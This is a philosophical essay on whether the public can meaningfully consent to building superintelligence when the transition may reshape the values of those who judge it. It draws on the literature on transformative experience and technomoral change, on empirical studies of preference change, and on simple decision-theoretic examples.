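# Consent to superintelligence when the transition changes the values of those who judge it

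## What is the problem of consenting to a change that alters our values?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Its backers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

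The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". On the stricter wording, humans would no longer be the best planners, advisers or persuaders in their own society. The transition is the passage from a society without superintelligence to one shaped by it. The earlier public is the people who judge the transition before it happens, and the later public is those who judge it afterwards, each by the values they hold at the time.

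### What the statement leaves open

Neither the statement nor its preamble defines public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the same two conditions, also without defining it. The declaration adds two principles, that decisions about AI's role in transforming society need democratic support and that people's control over their future should not be irreversibly limited. Neither text specifies whether a poll or a referendum would be enough, or whose votes would count. A ban that can be lifted needs some account of how people would agree to lift it. A permanent ban would avoid the question, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in the US Congress in September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

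The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected at once that the statement was too vague and lacked any detail on how to run such a moratorium, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour", according to the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

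That seems a fair defence of a campaign demand. It even works for the safety condition, since scientists can settle on tests later without changing what the tests are for. The definition of buy-in is harder to postpone. It has to specify whose buy-in counts and when, and if the transition changes people's values, whether there is buy-in may depend on those choices.

How the buy-in comes about matters too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembered hearing at the company that "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and would not let OpenAI build it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level in all areas.) Support won by a sales campaign would look like strong buy-in in a poll, but it is much less clear that it would amount to consent.

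### Asking before and asking after

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the press release that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." If somebody did ask, they could do so before or after the transition.

Prior consent is agreement that people give before they undergo the transition. The statement is most naturally read as requiring this kind of consent, since the prohibition would lift only once buy-in exists. People who give or withhold prior consent still have a choice, and their refusal can change what happens. But nobody has lived alongside superintelligence, so they have to rely on forecasts and descriptions.

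Ratification is approval that people give after an act, meant to make the act legitimate. Some people suspect that this is the only kind of approval new technologies ever get. One reader, commenting under thezvi's post, asked whether any technology from fire to the cellphone had ever met the statement's two conditions. If none has, then people usually come to accept a technology by using it, and the signatories are demanding something unprecedented. After the transition, the public would certainly know more about life with superintelligence than it did before. But people may no longer have a practical way to refuse, and if the transition has changed their values, they would be judging it by standards that came from the transition itself.

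That worry rests on a distinction between values and preferences. A preference is for one thing over another, say a human doctor over a machine. Values help to produce preferences. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversation with language models affects people's priorities, defines values as goals that hold across situations and whose importance is relative to that of other values. Attitudes, by contrast, attach to particular objects. A person may care about both her career and her relationship, and how she ranks them guides her when they conflict.

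People's preferences often change while their values stay the same. Someone who wants a long life switches medicines after reading the trial results, and nobody thinks the results have corrupted her judgement. A woman might oppose superintelligence because she ranks human self-government above comfort. She might later change her mind because she learns that the new systems leave self-government intact, in which case she is still applying her old values. Or she might change her mind because years of living with the systems have led her to rank comfort higher. A poll would record the same "yes" in both cases.

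A person's ranking of values normally changes slowly, over years, though the values that guide a particular judgement vary with the context. Superintelligence might speed up that slow change. The concern is reasonable because *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that even short chats with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.

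### The same problem in a single life

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in individuals, under the name "transformative experience", which comes from the title of L. A. Paul's 2014 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two kinds of change. In an epistemic transformation, a person learns what something is like and could not have learned it without the experience. A personal transformation changes her core preferences, goals or outlook. Tasting durian for the first time, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, is epistemically transformative because the taster learns what the fruit is like, but it leaves her otherwise much the same.

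A transformative choice is one whose outcome teaches the chooser what an experience is like, which she could not have known beforehand, and also changes her priorities. Becoming a parent is the standard example. On Paul's account, a childless person cannot know what having a child will be like for her, and once she has one, her priorities shift to center on the child.

Parenthood also shows why later satisfaction with a choice is hard to interpret. Sebo and Paul (2021) observe in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that many parents come to prefer having had their particular child, a preference they could not have held before that child existed. Sebo and Paul add that a woman who now wants one child might expect to prefer having none if she stays childless, and to prefer twins if she has twins. She would then approve of whichever outcome she got, so her contentment ten years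 later would be very weak evidence of whether she chose well.

Experience would never fill the gap completely either. Sebo and Paul argue that after the choice, the person who made it can value the life she has but still cannot accurately value the lives she turned down. The later public would be in the same position. Its members would know from experience what life with superintelligence is like, but not what their lives would have been like under a lasting prohibition. People living under that prohibition might be just as pleased with their lives.

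### Four possible pairs of verdicts

Simplify each public's judgement to a yes or a no, and four combinations are possible.

| Earlier public | Later public | What the verdicts suggest | Why they may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | People wanted the transition and are glad of it | The earlier public may have approved in ignorance, and the transition may have produced the later approval |
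| Rejects | Rejects | The transition is bad by the old values and by the new ones | Both may have judged wrongly, and the later "no" may come too late to undo anything |
| Rejects | Approves | People found out that their fears were mistaken | The transition may instead have given them values that favour it |
| Approves | Rejects | People found out that their hopes were mistaken | The transition may instead have given them values that condemn it |

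Double rejection, in which people reject the transition both before and after it changes their values, is the easiest combination to interpret. The two groups reach the same verdict despite having quite different values and information, so no one can defend the transition on behalf of either.

The case in which only the later public approves can come about in two ways. The builders may override the earlier public's refusal and afterwards point to a contented population. Or the refusal may hold, and the later approval is then only a forecast, offered to reluctant people as an assurance that they would be glad in the end. A rule that the earlier public always prevails looks unacceptable as it stands, because it lets people who do not know what they are refusing deny it to everyone who would have come to treasure it. Letting the later public always prevail looks unacceptable too, because anyone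 with the power to reshape people's values thoroughly enough could then gain retrospective permission for anything.

If the public approves of the transition beforehand but regrets it afterward, the builders can say that they had permission. The later public can reply that the people who gave it had different values and relied on descriptions that failed to convey what life with superintelligence would be like. People might regret the transition because life is worse than it sounded. The earlier public would have wanted to know that, and it would count against the transition even by their values. Or life might be exactly what the builders promised, but people no longer want it, which would not count against the transition by the earlier public's values.

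When the public before the transition and the public after it disagree about whether to accept it, it is hard to decide which should prevail. If they disagreed only because one knew less, the better-informed public should prevail, and that would normally be the later one. But if they disagreed only because their values had changed, neither could point to a mistake the other had made, and there is no neutral third public to appeal to. Real disagreement would probably have both causes, and a vote could not show how much each contributed.

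Approval by both the earlier and the later public is weaker evidence that a transition was good than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that the later public would approve 95 per cent of good transitions and 90 per cent of bad ones, because people's preferences adjust to whatever is available. Someone who initially gives the transition a 50 per cent chance of being good should raise that to only about 51 per cent on learning that the later public approves. Suppose also that the earlier public, voting with limited information, would approve 60 per cent of good transitions and 50 per cent of bad ones. Approval by both publics raises the chance to about 56 per cent, and even that assumes their errors are independent. The calculation also assumes a standard of "good" that belongs to neither public, and the mixed cases put that assumption in doubt.

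Consent can provide permission as well as evidence. A patient who agrees to an operation permits the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault, and the permission stands even if the operation goes badly. The earlier public's agreement might similarly authorise the transition without showing that it is a good idea. But a patient's permission is valid only if the patient understands roughly what the surgeon intends. The earlier public's ignorance about the transition makes its approval weak evidence, and may also prevent that approval from authorising the change.

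### A public also changes its members

Parenthood is an imperfect model for a society in one important respect, since a group can come to want different things by taking in new members and an individual cannot. Sebo and Paul hold that groups, like individuals, can undergo transformative experiences. A group may have no conscious experience of its own, but it can have beliefs, values and preferences in the relevant sense, for instance by endorsing statements or by acting in ways that make sense only in light of them. One of their examples is a company whose preferences change because it hires a new employee.

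Some philosophers say that a transformed person is in some sense a "different person", and they then have to explain in what sense, since she keeps her memories and legal identity. A public, however, can literally come to consist of different people. If sixty people in a public of a hundred oppose superintelligence and forty favour it, the transition may still happen. Suppose that over the following decades thirty of the opponents die, and thirty people who grew up with superintelligence and approve of it take their places. The public now approves by seventy to thirty, though nobody has changed their mind. It would be odd to say that the newcomers had learned better or given in, since they never held the old values.

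Replacement of this kind could begin well before any transition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a way to put a prohibition like the one in the statement into practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, and they think the agreement might have to last for decades. By its end, many of the people who first demanded the ban would be dead, and others would have to supply the buy-in. The agreement would also leave today's safe AI applications in use. The public that decided whether to allow superintelligence, even before any transition, could therefore consist largely of people who had grown up taking advice from earlier AI systems.

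## How does a technology change the values by which it is judged?

In 1980 David Collingridge described a problem with controlling technology that philosophers call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still steer it but cannot foresee what it will do to society. By the time they can see its effects, it is so entrenched that steering it is very hard. For example, people who bought petrol cars noticed the convenience at once, but the damage to air and climate became plain only after whole cities had come to depend on driving.

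The dilemma assumes that the people who finally see a technology's effects will judge them by the same standards as the people who could have prevented them. The philosophers of technology Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2018) drop this assumption in *Ethics from Within*. In their moral version of the dilemma, people who assess a technology early use values that it may later change, while people who assess it late may use values that it has already changed. In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) asks how people can still practise the ethics of technology if the standards for judging a device change along with it.

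Better forecasts would ease Collingridge's original dilemma, but they would help much less with the moral one. Suppose the earlier public had a reliable forecast that by 2060 most people would care less about self-government and would not miss it. People would then know what to expect, but they could still disagree about whether the change was a loss.

### How Google Glass unsettled privacy

Google introduced Glass in 2013. The glasses had a camera and an internet connection, and they laid digital information over the wearer's view. Google paid a good deal of attention to its users' privacy, which it understood as control over their own data. Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of Glass to see how people put the value of privacy into words while the technology was still new.

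*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) describes how Google Glass widened what people meant by privacy. Bystanders could not tell whether a wearer was filming, so they grew suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms. Control over data did not cover this problem. Some spoke of "the end of privacy as we know it", but people kept using the word. Its meaning grew to include civil inattention (the courtesy by which strangers notice one another and then look away), room to build an identity, and some boundary between what is remembered and what is forgotten.

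It is hard to say how much people's values had changed. A woman who objects when her date films her may have cared about that all her life and never needed to say so, because nobody could film her without holding up a camera. Online discussions only record what people say once the problem exists, so they do not show what the same people would have said five years earlier. The people who join such discussions are also not representative of the public.

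The study is stronger on timing, because it found people reinterpreting privacy while Glass was still a novelty and Google could easily have changed or dropped it. Kudina and Verbeek conclude that studying this "morality in the making" allows a modest kind of anticipation. The word "modest" seems right, since people's first reactions to a camera on somebody's face give little idea of what they would think after wearing one for twenty years.

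### Mechanisms of technomoral change

Philosophers call such shifts in values technomoral change. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Swierstra (2013) observes that most morality is routine. Decent people, for example, do not deliberate about whether to kill an irritating colleague. He calls these unexamined routines "cold" morality, and the open argument that follows when they stop working "hot" ethics. A new technology can disturb a routine and start such an argument, which may end in a new routine or a firmer version of the old one.

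The philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra distinguished six ways in which technology changes the values people use to judge it. Some concern how people decide, some how they relate to one another and some how they perceive the world. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their work, starts from this grouping.

A technology can change values by adding an option. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body working after the brain had stopped, so surgeons could use organs that would once have been useless. But under the prevailing definition of death, taking a vital organ from such a body meant killing the donor. In Swierstra's account, a new definition, brain death, resolved the conflict by counting the donor as already dead. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* uses the same case to argue that concepts also contribute to moral change. The ventilator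 created the possibility, but its moral implications took shape only together with the new concept of death.

New options also turn fate into choice. Parents of a severely disabled child once had to accept what had happened, and some came to find their lives richer for it. Now that doctors can test embryos before implanting them, parents who decline the test have made a decision, and other people may ask them to justify it. Swierstra points out that although nobody forces the test on them, their old attitude of acceptance becomes harder to maintain. After the transition, people who insisted on a human doctor or judge could be in a similar position.

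A technology can also change the consequences of breaking a rule. Swierstra argues that morals depend on sanctions as well as persuasion, and for centuries an unwanted pregnancy was the sanction against sex outside marriage. The contraceptive pill largely removed that sanction. Over the following decades, sex before marriage became acceptable in the Netherlands, women's sexual autonomy became a firm principle, and the law began to punish marital rape. The pill was only one cause of these changes, and many Dutch people still live by the rules of the 1950s. In a patriarchal marriage, the pill could weaken a woman's position because she could no longer refuse sex by pointing to the risk of pregnancy.

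Technology can change relationships in several ways. It can supply new kinds of partner. Until companion robots existed, people had no practical need to ask whether they owed a robot anything, or whether its company was worth as much as a friend's. Technology can also alter what people expect of each other. Email and smartphones made a prompt reply close to a duty at work, and some countries have since passed laws against demanding replies out of hours. Finally, it can shift power. In Danaher and Sætra's example, US car dealers pressured and misled their customers until buyers could compare prices online and hang up, after which the sales staff became more honest.

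The last mechanism is a change in what people perceive. Ultrasound shows a fetus as a separate being and a possible patient. Someone who already regarded it as a child may become more certain, while someone else may see a patient whose condition calls for a decision. Technology can also hide things. Swierstra notes that people who chopped their own firewood could see what heating did to the local environment, while people with central heating cannot.

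Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, van de Poel and Kudina try to explain what happens after a value has been unsettled. They treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. The process begins when a situation feels wrong before anyone can say why. This unease clashes with values that people already hold in a general form, which prompts an inquiry in which they work out what the problem is, try a response and see whether it helps. They may reinterpret a value for that one situation, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. If many people arrive at similar reinterpretations and carry them into new situations, the shared value itself changes (value adaptation). If no existing value helps, a new one may form (value emergence).

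Van de Poel and Kudina use the right to be forgotten as an example of adaptation. The early internet rested on the idea that it was good to remember everything for ever. Then people found that a teacher could lose her job over an old Facebook photograph with bottles of alcohol, or that a search for someone's name could bring up a sentence he had served long ago. They asked for the material to be taken down, the dispute reached the courts, and in 2014 a right to be forgotten entered European law. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the classification is debatable. A British statute of 1974 already let some old convictions lapse, so the value was hardly new.

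People in the middle of such an inquiry may hold the same values as before but not know what those values require. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that this kind of uncertainty helps explain why the early pregnancy test, the pill and brain death were so disruptive.

According to van de Poel and Kudina, technology changes values only indirectly, when people reflect on the problems it creates. If values changed only in this way, the later public's values would seem quite respectable, since its members would have reached them by thinking about real difficulties. But the contraceptive pill suggests that values can also change without such reflection. People may stop accepting a rule against sex before marriage because breaking it is no longer dangerous, even if no one has thought harder about whether the rule was right.

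### New values, new rankings and new facts

When Swierstra was young, hosts offered their guests cigarettes as a courtesy. Doing so today would shock people, because people have since learned from X-rays and computer-aided statistics how harmful smoking is. The custom reversed, but the value behind it, consideration for guests, did not change. Similarly, most Dutch general practitioners discouraged contraception while it was unreliable, because they feared sharing responsibility for the abortions that followed when it failed. Once the pill was available, the same wish to prevent abortions became a reason to prescribe it. In both cases, people applied values they already held to facts they had just learned.

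People may also keep the same values but rank them differently. Van de Poel and Kudina cite research on the COVID-19 pandemic which found that health and safety at first gained importance relative to economic welfare, democracy, privacy and equality, and that this shift later partly reversed. The cause was a virus rather than a technology, but the example shows that a society's ranking can change quickly and can also change back.

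Their example of a new value is sustainability. Plato worried about what farming and mining did to the earth, and the word dates from 1713, when Germans were concerned about replenishing their forests. But people in most countries began to use sustainability as a standard for judging economic development only in the late twentieth century, around the time of the Brundtland report of 1987.

One way to tell these changes apart is to imagine removing the new information. If cigarettes turned out to be harmless, the host would presumably offer them again. A person who has come to rank safety above privacy would not change her mind if she learned that the dangers were no greater than she had always thought, though she would still consider the loss of privacy bad. Someone with a new value would raise a consideration that her great-grandparents had no settled name for.

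*Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) adds that people can change their view of who counts morally or of how goods should be distributed. A value can also lose its moral weight, as chastity has in much of the West, or change in content while keeping its name, as privacy did when it went from a physical notion to one about information. A single technology can have several of these effects at once. The pill, for example, gave doctors a new fact and made chastity matter less to their patients.

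### Measured changes in what people want

Case histories like these don't show how large the shifts are, and they leave the cause in doubt. The division of Germany gave economists a better chance to measure a change in preferences. Between 1945 and 1990, the communist state in the East intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed income on a large scale, while West Germans lived under capitalism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated this as a natural experiment, reasoning that people's prior opinions about the welfare state had not determined which system they lived under.

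Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a long-running German household survey that asked people in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for groups such as families, the elderly and the sick, on a five-point scale from "only the state" to "only private forces". East Germans leaned further towards the state. About a third of the difference arose because the East had become poorer and now gained from redistribution, according to NBER's research summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*. The difference remained after they controlled for economic incentives, and it was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

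The study bears directly on ratification because the East German regime left people favouring the kind of state it had been. In a later draft, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) ask whether there is a "feedback process" from an economic regime to individual preferences. A regime that can produce some of its own support is close to what people fear from superintelligence. But East Germans had also brought that regime down, so favouring a strong state did not mean approving of everything the state did.

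Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the preferences of East and West Germans were converging and calculated that the gap would close completely in one to two generations, or roughly 20 to 40 years. That estimate now looks optimistic, because *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed significantly. It also found evidence, among people born after reunification, that parents were passing on their preferences, so preferences shaped by the East German system persisted even as people who had never lived under it replaced those who had.

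The German comparison can separate the effect of the regime from the effect of being poor, but it cannot show how the regime had its effect. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln suggest that schools may have indoctrinated people in the virtues of communism, or that people may have got used to an intrusive public sector. Either would produce the same answers on a five-point scale, but the difference matters a great deal for a theory of consent. Indoctrination is a form of manipulation, in which another agent deliberately shapes people's preferences or beliefs in ways that bypass their own judgement. Getting used to things produces adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without anyone intending it.

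The survey question also doesn't separate values from beliefs. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how people fare. Two people who care equally about fairness will want different welfare states if one thinks poverty is mostly due to bad luck and the other thinks it is mostly due to idleness. Some of what the economists measured as a preference may therefore be a belief about how society works, which argument or evidence could in principle correct.

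The German result concerns communism, a social system, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a technology could have a comparable effect. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) studied the arrival of cable television in rural India, using data that followed the same individuals over three years. Where cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, people became less likely to find it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and the preference for sons weakened. More girls enrolled in school and fertility fell, mainly because women spaced their births further apart. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education, and they brought rural attitudes to gender much closer to urban ones.

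Villages that get cable early might already have been changing faster than the rest. Jensen and Oster argue that such earlier trends do not explain their results. If they are right, the comparison separates the effect of cable from the general change in rural opinion, but it does not show why cable had that effect. Viewers may have learned how women live in cities, or grown attached to characters who lived differently. They may also have learned which answers sound respectable to an interviewer, though that could not account for the changes in schooling and births. A mother who starts sending her daughter to school may have new values, or may just have learned what an education can lead to.

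To serve as evidence about ratification, the television study would also have to show that viewers thought better of cable because of the attitudes it had given them. That is plausible, but Jensen and Oster measured attitudes to women and did not test it. The German evidence comes closer, because people there gave their opinion of the kind of policy they had grown up with.

### Whether deep values move at all

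Someone could accept all of this and still deny that people's deep values had changed. Perhaps everybody has always cared about health, fairness, freedom and a few other things, and technology only alters what those values recommend. If so, the earlier and later publics would share a standard and disagree only because they had different information. Swierstra offers this view some support by reporting that people differ rather little in which values they consider important, and differ mainly when they have to choose between them.

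The objection easily accounts for the cigarettes and the Dutch doctors. It can probably account for brain death too, since the rule against taking vital organs from the living survived and only the definition of death changed. But the definition changed when surgeons needed organs, so convenience may affect how people apply a value even while everyone sincerely affirms it.

The decline of chastity is harder to explain if values are stable. Some Dutch citizens went on living chastely after the pill arrived, so they evidently valued chastity for its own sake. Some of those who gave it up must once have valued it in the same way. A defender of stable values could say that chastity was only ever a means of preventing unwanted children, and that people gave it up when the pill did this better, which may be true of others.

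Whether sustainability is a new value depends on how it is described. It could be an old concern for one's descendants, applied to global industry. Van de Poel and Kudina reply that no existing value could deal with the problem alone, so people needed another. I doubt any historical fact would settle this, because a value as abstract as "concern for others" is compatible with almost any change in what people do. Values that abstract are stable, but they are very little help to a public deciding whether to accept superintelligence.

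The German figures support the same conclusion. An East German and a West German surveyed in 1997 might both have endorsed solidarity and self-reliance but still wanted different kinds of state. Differences in income and in beliefs about poverty explain some of that disagreement. The rest is a difference in how they rank those values, which is enough to reverse a verdict even when both sides hold the same ones.

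## What can a public know in advance about such a change?

Even if the transition would change how people rank their values, the public might still decide well if it knew enough beforehand. It could list the possible results, judge how good each would be and weigh them by how likely they are. L. A. Paul argues that in some life-changing choices a person cannot do this, however carefully they investigate. Her argument and most of the replies to it concern individuals, and not all of them apply to a public.

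### The missing number

In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would permanently give her immortal strength and new senses, but she would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood. All her friends have accepted. They drink only the blood of cows and chickens, love their new lives, and say they would never go back, but they cannot explain to a human what being a vampire is like.

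Under decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, she assigns a value and a probability to each possible outcome of each option. She multiplies the two, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total, its expected value. Rough figures are good enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her human life is worth 50 and that nine in ten people who become vampires are happy with it.

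| Option | Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay human | Life goes on much as now | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Become a vampire | She loves it | 0.9 | ? | ? |
| Become a vampire | She hates it | 0.1 | ? | ? |

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) uses the choice to have a child to explain why some outcomes can't be valued in advance. A rational choice requires at least an approximate value for each important outcome. In choices like this one, an outcome's value depends largely on what it would be like for the person living it, including the feelings and desires it would produce in her. She cannot know this until she has experienced it, so she has no rational basis for assigning the value that the choice requires.

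Paul uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show that some things can be learned only through experience. Mary is a scientist who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that until then, Mary cannot know whether red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly.

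Paul argues that the words "loves it" and "hates it" do not convey how good or bad the experience would be, and in the vampire case the decision depends on that. If hating it is worth −100 and loving it is worth 60, becoming a vampire has an expected value of 44 and she should stay human. If loving it is worth 80, the expected value is 62 and she should take the bite. She cannot tell from her friends' enthusiasm whether to use 60 or 80.

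Decision theorists have rules for people who do not know the probabilities, but these rules still require knowing how good or bad each outcome would be. A cautious person can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and an optimist can choose the one whose best outcome is best. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use either rule because she has eaten good and bad fish before. Paul also denies that a lucky guess makes a choice rational if the chooser had no grounds for it at the time.

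In a survey of the debate, also called *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) finds that Paul's argument depends on three assumptions about rational choice: that people consult real mental states when they value outcomes, that what an outcome is like matters greatly to its value, and that people have to find this out by imagining themselves in it. Some critics reject the first assumption. They hold that a rational person acts on her current preferences, so a transformative choice is just a highly uncertain one. Bykvist and Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), stress that Paul's conclusion holds only given what she regards as our culture's model of rational decision-making. They use the term "texture fetishist" for someone who judges outcomes mainly by how they feel.

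### Similar experiences and imagination

Harman argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) that people without children can know more about what parenthood is like than Paul thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that people who have looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, have some evidence of what it is like. Krishnamurthy argues that people can learn what having a child is like from similar types of experience, which might include babysitting or raising a cat. Sharadin (2015) thinks reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. For example, a prospective parent can expect to lose sleep and money, and may already know how both feel.

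Paul answers that babysitting teaches people how to hold a baby, but not what it is like to bear and raise their own. She adds that if Harman's earlier experiences did teach her enough, parenthood was not transformative for her, because the transformation had already happened. This reply preserves Paul's argument but narrows it, since whether a choice is transformative now depends on what the chooser has already lived through. It also allows for people with partial knowledge. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) describes a childless kindergarten teacher who enjoys caring for children and doesn't much mind the unpleasant tasks. He surely has some basis for estimating how much he would value being a father.

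People facing superintelligence have some related experience too. Everybody has been a child among adults who could do nearly everything better, and most people have relied on a doctor whose judgement they could not check. But children expect to catch up, and a patient can ask another human for a second opinion. Under superintelligence, strictly defined, machines would match or beat every human at almost every cognitive task, and no society has lived like that. Using today's AI systems teaches people something about parts of this change, such as taking advice from a machine, but much less about a world in which no human expert can tell whether the advice is good.

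Kind is more optimistic about imagination. She thinks imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary one, so someone who can picture her first evening of babysitting can gradually scale up to picturing parenthood, if her imagination is good enough. Mary is Paul's obvious counterexample, since she has never seen any colour and has nothing to scale up from. The same is true of someone who has always been deaf and wonders what hearing is like. Kind's reply is more convincing for parenthood, which has many familiar parts.

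Arpaly, another of Paul's critics, attributes the difficulty to details that never occur to people. Anyone could work out that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold before it reached the stomach, but most of us have never considered it. For a public, this kind of ignorance may be the more serious one. An early motorist could easily imagine travelling faster, but would probably not have thought of the out-of-town supermarket.

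Some evidence also suggests that unfamiliarity matters less than Paul supposes. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is mildly encouraging for prospective parents, but less so for a public considering superintelligence, because people can hear about parenthood from parents before they make their predictions.

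Paul also assumes, for simplicity, that the chooser can list the outcomes in the table. This is reasonable for parenthood, since billions of people have had children. Steele and Stefánsson, whose work Villiger discusses, see Paul's problem as a case of the more general problem of how to act rationally when the list of possible outcomes may grow. The earlier public has this problem in a severe form, because it would be missing whole rows of the table as well as some of the values.

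### Testimony without witnesses

Dougherty and colleagues separate knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. In their example, a funfair has a "Mystery Closet" in which customers undergo an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands have tried it and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what she would experience inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know that they should avoid it.

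Behaviour can also be evidence. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog chasing a seagull along a beach, but an onlooker can see that the dog is enjoying itself.

According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul accepts that relying on testimony is rational in the closet case. But she says that in many transformative cases people disagree widely about how good the experience was. She also thinks that even clear testimony leaves something out. Paul (2019) observes that a woman who is told she will be happier as a mother does not thereby know what being a mother will be like. Paul thinks an authentic choice has to come from the chooser's own grasp of the life she is choosing. She imagines Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but decides against having one solely because the data suggest otherwise, and she finds this way of deciding bizarre.

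Dougherty and colleagues reply that someone like Sally has simply learned something about how well parenthood would satisfy her own preferences. That seems right. Choosing authentically may require a person to aim at what she herself cares about, but it doesn't seem to forbid her from asking other people for evidence. Paul allows an exception when science can predict very accurately how an experience will turn out, as it perhaps can with heroin. A person can then refuse the experience both rationally and authentically without having tried it.

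A public deciding whether to accept superintelligence cannot question, observe or survey people who have been through the transition, because there are none. One country might let another go first and observe the results, but the other country's superintelligence would probably change life in the waiting country as well. Small trials could provide some evidence, though only about the parts of the transition that a trial can reproduce.

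Moss defends Paul by showing that even plentiful testimony may establish little. Suppose half of the people who have given birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who declined an epidural do. A pregnant woman can know that her own chance of finding it miraculous is 50 per cent only if she can rule out that she belongs to a group with different odds. People considering a transformative experience often cannot do this, because they may not know which of their traits matter.

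A single transition for all of humanity makes forecasting harder, because forecasters would first have to decide what kind of event it is. Most people will probably be glad of it if it is like the arrival of electricity, but many will not if it is more like the arrival of a powerful empire among people who cannot resist. Both comparisons fit some of the facts, and they give different odds. Even a good forecast for the average person might be badly wrong for a translator who loves her work, or for a patient hoping for a cure.

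### Choosing by known stakes

McKinnon replies to Paul that transitioning can be rational even for someone who does not know exactly what life afterwards will be like, if not transitioning is bad enough. Many trans people suffer from severe depression before transitioning and are at risk of suicide. This argument does not depend on testimony from people who have already transitioned.

Paul answers that her argument concerned only choices based on what an experience will be like, and that such a person is not choosing on that basis. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it concedes a great deal. In a footnote to her paper on parenthood, she imagines that Australia pays foreigners a large reward for trying Vegemite, a salty yeast spread. A visitor could rationally accept because the money would clearly outweigh the taste, whatever it turned out to be. Villiger reports that Campbell and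 Mosquera make a similar point about bad outcomes, which is that people don't need to imagine what being attacked by sharks is like to decide against it.

The public before the transition can reason the same way. A citizen can weigh human extinction without knowing what it is like, and presumably there is no experience of it to know about. She can also weigh a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built, because she knows from history what happens to people who have no say in how they are ruled. The argument can also support building superintelligence. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure has much the same kind of reason as McKinnon's chooser. For most people, though, the present is not so bad that almost any change would be worth the risk.

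How much a public can conclude from the known stakes depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose again that life as it is now has a value of 50, and suppose that catastrophe has a value of −10,000. Both figures are invented. "Life with superintelligence" here means life if the catastrophe does not happen.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value that life with superintelligence must exceed to justify the risk |
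|---|---|
| 10 per cent | About 1,167 |
| 1 per cent | About 152 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 60 |

At a 10 per cent risk, life with superintelligence would have to score more than twenty times as high as life today. A public confident that no life could be that good could refuse without knowing much about what that life would be like. Some people would dispute that no life could be that good, and Paul warns that the unknown value of an experience might be so high or so low that nothing else matters. Anyone who promises a life better than humans can imagine is therefore relying on a value that the public does not know.

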